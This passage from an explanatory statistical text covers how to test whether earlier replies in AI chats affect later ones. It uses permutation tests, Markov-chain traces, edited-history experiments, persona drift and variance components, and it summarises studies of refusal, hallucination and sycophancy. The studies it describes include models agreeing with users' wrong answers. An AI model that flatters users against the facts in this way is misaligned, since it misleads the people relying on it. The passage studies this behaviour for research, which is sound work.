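This averages over conversations in which at least one reply follows a warm one. With n = 3 and p = 0.5, it gives 5/12, as in the coin example. With n = 20 and p = 0.5, (1−p)^n and (1−p)^(n−1) are tiny, so the result is very close to (0.5 − 0.05) × 20/19, or 0.474. For a trait that appears in 20% of replies, again with n = 20, the result is 0.161. The expected gap between the share after a warm reply and the share after a curt one is −1/(n−1) for any value of p, which for 20 replies is −1/19, or about −0.053.

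The bias of −0.053 hardly matters in a single conversation, where chance typically moves the gap by about 0.23 in either direction. It matters much more in an average over 100 conversations, because the typical chance error falls to about 0.023 while the bias stays the same. A researcher who expected an average gap of zero would probably conclude that the model avoids repeating its own tone, even though each reply was independent of the last.

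Pooling all the replies into one count nearly removes this bias but can introduce a worse one in the opposite direction. Suppose one system prompt makes 80% of replies warm in half the conversations, another makes 20% warm in the other half, and the order within each conversation is random. In the pooled count, 68% of the replies that follow a warm reply are warm, compared with 32% of those that follow a curt one. This 36-point gap comes entirely from *heterogeneity*, meaning that the underlying rate differs between conversations. A warm reply is more likely to come from a mostly warm conversation, where the next reply will probably be warm too. Ritzwoller and Romano avoid both problems by shuffling each player's shots separately before combining the results, and a researcher can do the same with the replies in each conversation.

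### A permutation test, step by step

Here is an invented conversation of 20 replies, with W for warm and C for curt. The spaces only mark the changes of tone:

WWWW CCC WWWW CCCCC WW CC

Each of the ten warm replies is followed by another reply, and seven of those next replies are warm, a share of 0.70. The last of the ten curt replies ends the conversation, so only nine are followed by another reply. Two of those nine next replies are warm, a share of 0.22. The gap between the two shares is about 0.48.

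If every reply had the same chance of being warm, regardless of the replies before it, all 184,756 ways of arranging ten Ws and ten Cs would be equally likely. A computer would normally shuffle the labels about 10,000 times to sample these orders, but this example is simple enough to count exactly.

**Count the orders with a gap at least as large.** When there are equal numbers of warm and curt replies, the gap depends only on how many blocks of identical replies the conversation contains. Fewer blocks mean a larger gap. This conversation has six, three warm and three curt. To cut ten replies into three blocks, choose two of the nine places between them, which can be done in 36 ways. The warm replies and the curt replies each have 36 possibilities, and either tone can come first, so there are 2 × 36 × 36 = 2,592 orders with six blocks. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

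| Blocks | Gap | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 162 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 648 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 2,592 |

The total is 3,422 orders out of 184,756, which gives a p-value of 1.9%. At the usual 5% threshold, we reject the hypothesis that the order is random. The result is fairly close to the threshold, because one more change of tone would have made seven blocks and raised the p-value to 5.1%.

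The average gap over all 184,756 orders is exactly −1/19, the bias from the formula. The real gap of 0.48 is therefore further from the average expected by chance than from zero, and the test accounts for this automatically.

The result depends on choices that the researcher should make before looking at the data. If the researcher looks at what follows streaks of three replies instead of single replies, the same conversation shows no sign of a pattern. Two of the four replies that follow three warm ones are warm, and so are two of the four that follow three curt ones. Someone who tries several streak lengths and reports only the best result will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. A person who labels the replies from top to bottom may also call an ambiguous one warm because the previous one was, which creates streaks that aren't in the text. It's safer to label the replies one at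 a time in a random order.

### Why the order might matter

A low p-value is evidence that the order matters, but not of why it matters. Miller and Sanjurjo distinguish two ways a player could become streaky. In "positive feedback", a hit itself makes the next hit more likely. In a "regime shift", something other than the hits puts the player into a hot state for a while, and the run of hits results from that state.

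In a chat, positive feedback is carryover, where one reply makes similar replies more likely later. Testing whether language models really show it requires experiments that alter the earlier replies. A regime shift could be a switch to another model halfway through the chat. Both would produce long blocks of warm and curt replies, and shuffling the labels can't distinguish the two causes.

The user's messages are probably the most common cause of streaks. Someone who talks about a bereavement for six messages and then asks for help with a spreadsheet for six more will probably get a block of warm replies followed by a block of plain ones. The test would correctly reject randomness, but the change of topic would have caused the pattern. Basketball has the same problem, because some shots are harder than others. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) extends the permutation test to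 real games with a model that estimates the chance of making each shot from details such as the number of dribbles beforehand.

The user may also react to the model, as defenders react to a player who keeps scoring. She may hide carryover by answering a curt reply with a friendly joke, or exaggerate it by becoming curt herself. A researcher can remove both problems by writing all the messages in advance and sending them in a random order. Topics then form blocks only by chance, and the model's replies can't affect the next message.

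### How many replies a test needs

Most conversations are too short for this test. Ritzwoller and Romano give an approximate formula for the number of observations needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, it comes to

N = (2.49 / (2ζε))²

where N is the total number of replies in all the conversations, ζ is the share of conversations in which there is any carryover, and ε is how far the chance of repeating the previous tone exceeds 50% in those conversations. The formula assumes that warm and curt replies are equally common overall.

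If every conversation has carryover and each reply has a 70% chance of repeating the previous tone, about 39 replies are enough to detect it. At 60% it takes about 155 replies, and at 55% about 620. If only half the conversations have carryover, these numbers quadruple. In a single chat of 20 replies, carryover at the 60% level would go undetected more than three times out of four, so a user who finds none in one ordinary chat has learned very little. A researcher can detect fairly weak carryover by combining a few dozen scripted chats.

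These figures are for the best case, in which only the preceding reply affects the next one and the test measures exactly that effect. If a tone carries over only after three similar replies in a row, a test for streaks of three needs about four times as many replies to detect a change of the same size, and a test based on only the preceding reply would need even more.

### A steady character leaves no trace in the order

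The test has low power, but its more basic limitation is that it can't detect a character that stays constant throughout a conversation. Suppose a system prompt gives every reply a 90% chance of being warm. The conversation has a strong and lasting character, but its few curt replies are scattered at random, so shuffling the replies makes no systematic difference. However long the conversation is, the test will reject randomness no more often than it would for a series of fair coin flips.

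The test cannot detect some kinds of carryover for the same reason. In the example of an early turn that persists, each later reply matches the first reply nine times out of ten. All the later replies therefore have the same chance of being warm, so their order is random, just as it is under a warm system prompt. If each reply instead matched the one immediately before it nine times out of ten, the tone would change about twice in 20 replies, leaving a few long blocks that the test could detect. Even then, about one such conversation in seven would never change tone.

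In the extreme case, all 20 replies in a conversation are warm. Every shuffle then gives the same sequence, so the order of the replies can't show whether the instance has a character of its own. The evidence for that is the high average, which means something only in comparison with the averages of other conversations. To a user, this conversation would seem the clearest possible example of an instance with its own character, and she may be right.

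## Do earlier replies in a conversation change later ones?

Earlier replies change later ones, but probably less than streaks of similar behaviour in a transcript suggest. When researchers edit a model's past replies and leave the user's messages alone, some of its later replies change, which is clear evidence of an effect. A count of how often a behaviour repeats from one reply to the next is harder to interpret, because users tend to ask similar questions in a row.

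### A conversation as a two-state chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) counted repetitions of three behaviours: refusal, hallucination (defined broadly as any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (going along with the user against the facts). They used two sets of questions for each behaviour. In one sycophancy set (S-neg), the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. In the other (S-pos), the user gives the right answer but insists that they are usually wrong, and a sycophantic model says the answer is false.

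A program ordered the questions by starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the unused question closest in meaning to the last. Each conversation was a stretch of 20 consecutive questions from this sequence. The model answered them one at a time, with its earlier replies in context. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each set on each of three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used *greedy decoding* (temperature zero), so any difference between two replies came from the text before them and not from random draws. A program labelled the replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers checked 900 labels by hand and found that 6.5% were wrong.

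They then treated each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state. Here the two states are "behaviour present" and "behaviour absent", and a table called the transition matrix gives the chance of moving from each state to each state. Its *trace* is the sum of the two chances of staying put:

trace = P(present after present) + P(absent after absent)

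If the previous reply makes no difference, the behaviour has the same chance p in both cases, so the trace is p + (1 − p) = 1. The amount above 1 is how much more often the behaviour appears after a reply that shows it than after one that doesn't. The basketball researchers measured the same difference after hits and misses. With 100 conversations pooled, the small-sample bias is negligible.

| Questions | Behaviour | Rate after the behaviour | Rate after its absence | Trace |
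|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 90% | 33% | 1.57 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 89% | 30% | 1.59 |
| S-pos | Sycophancy | 55% | 23% | 1.33 |
| S-neg | Sycophancy | 25% | 11% | 1.14 |
| Natural Questions | Hallucination | 74% | 62% | 1.13 |
| TriviaQA | Hallucination | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |

These figures are averages over the three models, and the mean trace is 1.31. The closed models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 1.02 and 1.14 for hallucination and between 0.99 and 1.40 for sycophancy. The researchers did not test them for refusal because the companies' filters can intervene.

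On Natural Questions, the models got 74% of questions wrong after a wrong answer, but they also got 62% wrong after a right answer, so most of the 74% reflects how hard the questions were. Simhi and colleagues instead take the 74% as a sign that "hallucinations reinforce future hallucinations".

Even if all of the trace's excess over 1 were carryover, it would not last long. In a two-state chain, the effect of one reply on later ones shrinks by the same factor with every reply. With a trace of 1.31, whether one reply shows the behaviour shifts the chance of seeing it by 31 percentage points in the next reply, 10 points in the one after and 3 points in the third. With 1.59, the highest value in the table, about 7 points are left after five replies. A chain like this produces runs of a few similar replies, but a chance warm opening would not keep an instance warm for a whole afternoon.

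### How similar questions imitate carryover

The study did not present its questions in random order. For example, one request in SORRY-Bench asks for the fastest way to become dangerously thin, and the next requests are likely to be about extreme dieting too. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, even if it can't see its earlier replies.

The earlier example of two system prompts, with constant rates of 0.8 and 0.2, shows how large this effect can be. The pooled gap there was 36 points, so the trace is 1.36, which is higher than the study's mean even though the example has no carryover.

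The trace can be calculated for any mixture of constant rates. If μ is the average rate and V is the variance of the rates among conversations, two neighbouring replies both show the behaviour with probability μ² + V. Dividing this by μ gives the first of the two rates below, and the second follows in the same way:

P(present after present) = μ + V/μ

P(absent after absent) = (1 − μ) + V/(1 − μ)

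and adding the two gives

trace − 1 = V / (μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the total variance of a single reply scored as 1 or 0, and V is the part that comes from differences between conversations. The excess over 1 is therefore the share of the variance due to those differences, called the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). In the example, V is 0.09 and μ(1 − μ) is 0.25, so the ICC is 0.36.

A statistic that seems to measure streaks may therefore be measuring how much conversations differ. The models refused about 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests overall. Differences between conversations could produce the trace of 1.57 on their own if refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. That spread is wide but possible if the models nearly always refuse the requests in some stretches of the sequence and usually answer those in others.

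### True and spurious state dependence

Economists met this problem when they studied unemployment, because people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separated two explanations. In *true state dependence*, being unemployed itself raises the risk of later unemployment, so an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would be at lower risk. In *spurious state dependence*, people differ in some lasting way that nobody has measured, and past unemployment is only a sign of who is at higher risk. The distinction matters for policy because a temporary programme that keeps people in work will have lasting benefits only if unemployment itself does damage.

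A user whose chat has turned curt faces a similar choice. Deleting the curt replies should help if they are causing more of them, but it won't if her questions are the cause.

Heckman illustrated the possibilities with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means the event happens. In the table below, the event is a refusal.

| What happens to the urns | Equivalent in conversations | Does a refusal predict another? | Does it cause another? |
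|---|---|---|---|
| All are identical and never change | Every request has the same chance of refusal | No | No |
| Each has its own mix, which never changes | Each conversation has its own steady rate | Yes | No |
| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Each refusal makes later ones more likely | Yes | Yes |
| Some balls are swapped at random after every draw | The topic shifts gradually, whatever the model replies | Yes, but less and less over time | No |

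The urn with random swaps most closely matches a sequence of neighbouring questions, since each question resembles the next more than it resembles one ten places later. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply was the best predictor of the next, while the two before it were more weakly associated with it. They read this as a measure of how far back earlier replies still influence later ones, but a gradually shifting topic would produce the same pattern.

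Heckman handles steady differences between people by comparing each person only with their own average. Shuffling the replies within each conversation handles steady differences between conversations in much the same way. Neither method removes the effect of a topic that shifts during the conversation, because similar questions are next to each other in the real order but not in the shuffled one. True and spurious dependence can also occur together. In Heckman's data on married women, past employment did raise later employment among those past their childbearing years, but methods that handled the differences between women badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

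### Shuffled topics and repeated questions

In the first of two checks, Simhi and colleagues put the questions in random order, and the mean trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. The two values for refusal fell from 1.57 to 1.09 and from 1.59 to 1.04, and the two for hallucination were 1.00 and 1.01. They concluded that carryover requires a coherent conversation and disappears when the topic keeps changing.

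The other explanation predicts the same fall, because shuffling separates the similar questions. Random order works like a randomised experiment because one question no longer predicts the next, so any remaining dependence must come from the history. The excess of 0.06 is probably the cleanest estimate of true carryover in the study. But it applies to conversations that jump between topics, and a model may well rely more on its earlier replies when they are relevant.

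The second check keeps the topics in order and looks at the same question on different occasions. The researchers cut the pool from 5,000 questions to 200 so that questions would recur, and kept only those that had come up both after a reply with the behaviour and after a reply without it. They did this with one model, Llama-3.1. Adding the two rates of staying put in their published results gives:

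- 1.03 for both hallucination sets
- 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal
- 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy

The average is about 1.10, so roughly a third of the original excess is left. The two rows of the published table seem to have swapped labels, but this doesn't affect the sums.

That fraction is only a rough guide. The 1.31 is an average over three models and large pools of questions, while the 1.10 comes from one model and a small pool. The second analysis also leaves out requests that always follow a refusal, which happens when everything near them in the sequence is just as harmful. Those requests contribute heavily to the original trace, and nobody knows how the model would have responded to them after an ordinary answer.

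The researchers waited for both kinds of preceding reply to occur instead of writing them. Under greedy decoding, apart from rare rounding effects, a model gives a different reply only if something earlier in the text was different, so the two replies to the same question must have followed different conversations. Earlier questions could have affected both the preceding reply and the current one. The paper acknowledges that it does not demonstrate causality.

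The study does show that earlier conversation can change a reply without making it more like the previous one. When a question recurred, Llama-3.1 showed the behaviour in some replies but not others for 9 to 33% of questions in the topical order, depending on the set, and for 8 to 25% in the shuffled order. The shuffled traces are close to 1, so most of these changes can't be repetitions of the previous reply.

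### A geometric trap?

Simhi and colleagues also examined the internal states of the three open models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which can be treated as a direction in space. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the model's layers. They averaged the states for replies that showed the behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages.

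The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). When a model switched from one state to the other, its hidden state turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, as if it kept part of the earlier state. The researchers call this a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for the model to leave its current behaviour.

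Shuffling the topics left the angles about the same but lowered the traces almost to 1, which counts against a trap. So a wide angle isn't enough to trap a model in a behaviour. It may show only that refusing and answering are very different states inside the model, while hallucinating and answering correctly are much alike. The 18 points also cluster by behaviour, so the correlation largely reflects a comparison of three behaviours. Refusal could come out highest on both measures because harmful requests are easy to recognise and neighbouring requests are usually harmful too.

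### Editing the earlier replies

The direct way to test for carryover is to change the earlier replies and keep the user's messages the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model received a list of words with a number for each. In every message the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the first 99 or so replies themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and then tested the model at the 100th. They counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

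The models made more errors when more errors had been planted in their earlier answers. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone did not make them less accurate, but planted errors did. This is true state dependence in Heckman's sense. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

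Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but among tasks with a pass or fail result, 303 of 595 failures became passes and 195 of 1,329 passes became failures. Removing the earlier replies helped when the task was to call software functions and hurt when it was to write code.

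Some of those results would have changed even without an edit. The models ran at temperature zero, but when the researchers repeated 60 of their most effective edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. They therefore ran a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, on conversations that had gone badly, comparing 219 edits of a single reply with an unedited replay. The edit improved the final score in 57 cases, lowered it in 35 and made no difference in 127. In the wider set of single edits, the effect was almost the same however far back the edited reply was. This fits poorly with a simple chain, in which the latest reply should matter most.

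These scores measure success at a task, but a user who senses a character cares more about manner. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using logs of real chats. GPT-5.2 wrote 729 new replies across 150 conversations, and another model flagged 104 of them (14%) for wrongly carrying over something from earlier replies. In one case a user switched plotting methods, and the model kept a setting that suited only the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the errors disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested, which was partly inevitable because the model could no longer see what it had carried over.

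Only six of the flagged replies were in the category that covers wordy reasoning and habits of style. But the researchers were looking for harmful carryover, so a friendly tone that continued would not have counted. None of these editing experiments measured warmth. A similar experiment could do so by starting with either a warm or a curt first reply, keeping the user's messages the same, and scoring the warmth of the tenth reply.

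### Drift over long conversations

Conversations can also *drift*, meaning that they change steadily as they get longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) instructed seven models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the sitcom boss Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and made ordinary requests in others, such as for recipes and travel plans. The user's messages were the same for every model and character, so the user did not react to the replies. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers gave the model the text so far, followed by test questions.

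With ordinary requests, the models' replies were significantly less true to their assigned characters by the seventh round, while in interviews this happened only near the end. The models moved back towards the way they behaved with no persona rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from those without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models drifted less. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction at the start.

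This is also evidence against strong carryover of style. By the later rounds, the context contained dozens of replies written in character. If each one made the next more likely to be in character, the persona should have persisted, but it only partly did.

Drift can also take a model away from its usual manner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the text of a long programming session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might choose Python. Replies were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner, and in 17 of the models they scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from a shuffled or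 unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause was the kind of text rather than the history of that particular conversation.

The topic of the conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), GPT-5 played the user in simulated conversations with Qwen3-32B. Judging by its internal activity, Qwen stayed close to its usual assistant character when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

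A stable character is a persistent difference between conversations. Drift is a change within a conversation, and many conversations may drift in the same way. Suppose one instance is warm in 80% of its replies and another in 60%, and both rates fall by 20 points over 100 replies. Both have drifted, but the first is still warmer. If both rates move to 50% instead, the difference between them disappears. The fading personas are closer to the second case, since each model moved towards the same default whichever character it started with.

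Drift can also make the trace misleading. Suppose every conversation has 20 independent replies, with a warm rate of 80% in the first ten and 20% in the last ten. The pooled trace is about 1.32, almost as high as in the example with two kinds of conversation, but the ICC is zero because every conversation has the same expected average. The trace equals 1 plus the ICC only if each conversation keeps a constant rate. To find out whether two instances differ, a researcher has to compare them at the same point in their conversations, such as the fifth reply.

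## How can variation be divided among model, prompt, conversation and reply?

A researcher who has rated the warmth of many replies from many conversations can split the variance of the ratings into parts, called *variance components*, that come from differences between models, between prompts, between conversations, and between replies within a conversation. The conversation component measures how much conversations differ when the model and prompt are the same, so it is the most relevant one for a user who thinks her two chats have different characters.

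### Splitting the variance in two

The method rests on the *law of total variance*. If Y is the score of a reply and C is the conversation it comes from, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

E[Y | C] is the average score conversation C would have if it produced replies forever. The first term measures how much these long-run averages differ between conversations, and the second measures how much replies typically vary around their own conversation's average.

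In the earlier example, the two system prompts had warm rates of 80% and 20%. If a warm reply is scored as 1 and a curt one as 0, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is between conversations and 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) is within each conversation. A fair coin flip has the same total variance, so someone who sees the replies without knowing which conversation each came from can't tell that the conversations differ.

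*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the law to tests of language models, with test questions in place of conversations. Averaging many answers to each question reduces the variance within questions but not the variance between them.

### The full model

With several models and prompts, the score of a reply becomes a sum of six terms:

score = grand mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + conversation + reply

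Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, use the same equation without the conversation term, because each of their runs produced only one answer. Here is how the terms might add up to a warmth score of 5.5 out of 10:

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | Average over all models and prompts | 5.0 |
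| Model | How much warmer this model is than the average model | +0.8 |
| Prompt | How much warmer this prompt makes the average model | +0.5 |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | Any extra effect of this prompt on this model | −0.3 |
| Conversation | How much warmer this conversation is than others with the same model and prompt | +0.6 |
| Reply | Whatever is left | −1.1 |

The interaction between model and prompt matters because an instruction to be brief might make one model crisp and another rude. In the study by Haase and colleagues, it accounted for about 12% of the variance in how original the ideas were. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

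Models and prompts are *crossed*, because every model can receive every prompt. Conversations are *nested*, because each belongs to a single model and prompt. The seventh conversation with Claude has no special connection to the seventh with ChatGPT. Replies are nested within conversations in the same way. But if the researcher uses the same scripted messages in every conversation, the messages are crossed with the conversations, and she should add a term for them. Some messages get warmer replies than others, and without a message term, those differences would count as variation between replies and make the conversation component look too small.

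She must also decide whether each term is *fixed*, meaning she cares only about the cases she tested, or *random*, meaning those cases represent a larger population. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompt wordings as random because many others would have worked as well. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately, and temperature as fixed because it is more like a drug dose. Conversations are nearly always random, because even a user who cares about one particular chat must look at others to learn how much chats usually differ.

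### Twenty conversations, five replies each

Suppose the researcher runs 20 conversations with one model and one prompt. She sends the same five messages in each conversation, chosen to produce equally warm replies on average, and scores each reply's warmth from 0 to 10. Only the conversation and reply terms can vary, and she estimates their variances from two *mean squares*.

She calculates the mean square within conversations by squaring each reply's distance from its conversation's average, adding up the 100 squares and dividing by 20 × (5 − 1) = 80. Suppose the result is 1.5. She calculates the mean square between conversations by squaring the distance of each conversation's average from the overall average, adding up the 20 squares, multiplying by 5 and dividing by 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose this gives 3.0.

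If the conversations had no differences in character, both mean squares would estimate the variance of a reply, and they would be about equal. Real differences raise only the one between conversations, whose expected value is

reply component + 5 × conversation component

The estimates follow:

- The reply component is 1.5.
- The conversation component is (3.0 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.30.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 1.5) = 0.17.
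- The ratio of the mean squares, called F, is 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0. With 19 and 80 degrees of freedom (the two divisors), chance alone would produce a ratio this high about 2% of the time.

The conversations probably differ, but not by much. The conversation component has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, compared with 1.2 points for replies within a conversation. The ICC is 0.17, so we can learn little about a conversation from a single reply.

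An average of five replies says more. The 20 conversation averages have a variance of 3.0 / 5 = 0.60. Luck in the choice of replies contributes 1.5 / 5 = 0.30 of this, and the other 0.30 is real. The *reliability* of an average is the share of its variance that is real, here 0.5. For an average of k replies, it is

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which is the formula used earlier for people's weekly averages. In this example it simplifies to k / (k + 5). The reliability is 0.17 for one reply, 0.67 for ten and 0.8 for 20, and it takes 45 replies to reach 0.9.

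The formula applies to any repeated measurement. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents five times in each of several hundred configurations, which differed in, for example, the model, time limit and instructions. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 54%. A single run therefore has a reliability of 0.46, and the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81. This is consistent with the researchers' advice that comparing configurations takes about five runs.

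### Why the warmest chat cools down

Suppose one of the 20 conversations has an average two points above the rest. Its long-run average is probably not that high. The best estimate is

overall average + reliability × (conversation's average − overall average)

With a reliability of 0.5, a conversation that scores two points above average for warmth is probably only about one point warmer than average. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. It is needed because very warm conversations are rare, so a two-point lead is more likely to come from a fairly warm conversation whose score was raised by chance. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the two components are correct, there is a 95% chance that the true lead is between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

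The same reasoning predicts *regression to the mean*. The luck in the first five replies will not carry over, so we should expect the next five to average one point above the rest, not two. A user who picked out this chat for its warmth may take the drop to mean that the model has grown tired of her or that the company has changed something. The coldest chat will get warmer for the same reason.

Drift can also make a warm conversation cooler, but it takes longer. Regression to the mean happens once, when the user moves from the replies that caught her attention to new ones. The five replies after the new ones should still be about one point above average, whereas drift would probably make them cooler still.

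The estimate should shrink towards the average of comparable conversations. If the user has chosen ChatGPT's Friendly personality, she should compare her chat with other Friendly chats. The average warmth of all chats would be lower, so shrinking towards it would make her chat seem colder than it is.

### Short-lived carryover can look like character

These calculations assume that each reply varies independently around a constant level for its conversation. Carryover from one reply to the next breaks this assumption, and even a little of it changes the results a lot.

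The average trace of 1.31 that Simhi and colleagues found when neighbouring questions were similar implies a correlation of 0.31 between one reply and the next, which soon fades over later replies. Suppose this is the only link between replies, and no conversation has a lasting character. The average of five consecutive replies then has 1.64 times the variance it would have if the replies were independent, because neighbouring replies tend to be high or low together. The mean square between conversations rises by the same factor. Replies within a conversation also look more alike than independent replies would, which lowers the mean square within conversations to 0.84 times the true variance of a reply. The expected ratio is 1.64 / 0.84, or about 1.95, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.16.

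That almost exactly matches the result of the worked example. The researcher's result might therefore come from a dependence between nearby replies that fades within three or four replies, although it looks like 20 conversations with slightly different characters. Much of the 0.31 was probably due to the similar questions, so true carryover may be weaker. She can guard against carryover by scoring only every fifth reply, because the correlation at that distance would be about 0.003.

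### Why one reply per conversation is not enough

If the researcher had collected one reply from each of 100 conversations, she could have estimated only the total variance, about 1.80. She could not have told whether the conversation component was 0.30 and the reply component 1.50, or whether either one was zero, because the average of a single reply is just that reply.

In two experiments in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with varying degrees of ADHD, and three of the same models rated how strongly the symptoms came across. One experiment used 3,473 single-reply conversations, and its statistical model had only a residual term for the variation left after persona, model and prompt. In the other, the raters scored each of 1,370 conversations at three points over 18 turns, so the researchers could add separate terms for the conversation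 and the turn. The separation isn't quite clean, because each rating covered everything the model had written so far. Later ratings therefore included text the raters had already judged, which probably made the conversation component larger.

Researchers need both experiments because, as *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) explains, stability between conversations and stability within them are separate properties.

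The problem of single observations can arise at any level. Haase and colleagues point out that with one run per prompt, a difference between two prompts could be due entirely to sampling. In the worked example, an instance might be warm about a bereavement and curt about a spreadsheet, a pattern that would recur if the researcher could ask again. But this conversation-by-message interaction can't be separated from noise, because each message gets only one reply in each conversation, so both end up in the reply component. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in a study where seven models each scored every text once.

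### Missing terms end up in other components

Suppose the researcher now uses several models and prompts but leaves their interaction, which has a variance of 0.20, out of the analysis. Every reply in a conversation shares the same model and prompt, so the interaction raises or lowers them all together, just as an effect of the conversation itself would. She will then estimate the conversation component at about 0.50 instead of 0.30 and the ICC at 0.25 instead of 0.17, and nothing in the output will show the error.

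Differences that she didn't record have the same effect. If web search was on in some conversations and made the replies curter, the effect of search will count as a difference between conversations. The 46% that Wiedmann and colleagues found probably includes a similar effect, because it pools three tasks, and some of the variance between configurations may come from the tasks.

Leaving out a term can also make an average look more precise than it is. Suppose someone wants to know how warm a model is and can afford to score 100 replies. With the components from the worked example, the error depends on how she spreads them:

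| Design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation with 100 replies | 0.30 + 1.5/100 = 0.315 | 0.56 |
| 20 conversations with 5 replies each | 0.30/20 + 1.5/100 = 0.030 | 0.17 |
| 100 conversations with 1 reply each | 0.30/100 + 1.5/100 = 0.018 | 0.13 |

If she took all 100 replies from one conversation and ignored the conversation term, she would calculate a standard error of about 0.12, when it is really 0.56. With more replies, her calculated error would keep shrinking while the real one stayed above 0.55. Messing found the same problem in studies that use models to score text. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small because they ignored the choice of scoring model and the wording of the prompt.

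### What counts as error depends on the claim

The best design in the table, 100 conversations with one reply each, is useless for studying differences between conversations. Those differences get in the way of measuring a model, but they are what the user with two chats wants to know about.

*Generalizability theory* builds on this point. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced it in 1963 for tests of people, and Robert Brennan later wrote a standard textbook on it. The researcher first names the *object of measurement*, which is what the scores should tell apart, and then lists the *facets*, which are conditions that could have been different without changing the research question, such as the wording of a prompt. Variation due to the facets is error if it changes how the objects compare. The researcher estimates all the components of variation in a "G-study" and then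 uses them in a "D-study", as in the table above, to predict how reliable other designs would be.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method with simulated data. Three language models score how appropriate 120 emails are, in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each model scores every email five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, giving 7,200 scores. When one model repeats its scoring with the same wording, the agreement is about 0.93. But if another model or wording would have been equally acceptable, disagreements between them also count as error, and the reliability of a single score falls to 0.74. Five scores from one model and wording raise it only to 0.78, while four scores from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

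Whether a component counts as error or as the main finding depends on the claim being tested. Kishore's largest source of error is that models disagree about which emails are better. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, look for this kind of disagreement. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words for qualities such as morality and emotional intensity, with five repetitions. On average, 17% of the variance came from models rating particular words differently, after allowing for each model's tendency to give high or low ratings overall. They treat this interaction as a sign that each model has an individual character.

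High reliability for one claim is therefore weak evidence of reliability for another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' trait scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs, so the questionnaire can clearly distinguish the 25 models. But the models vary so much that the correlation could be this high even if two conversations with the same model differed.

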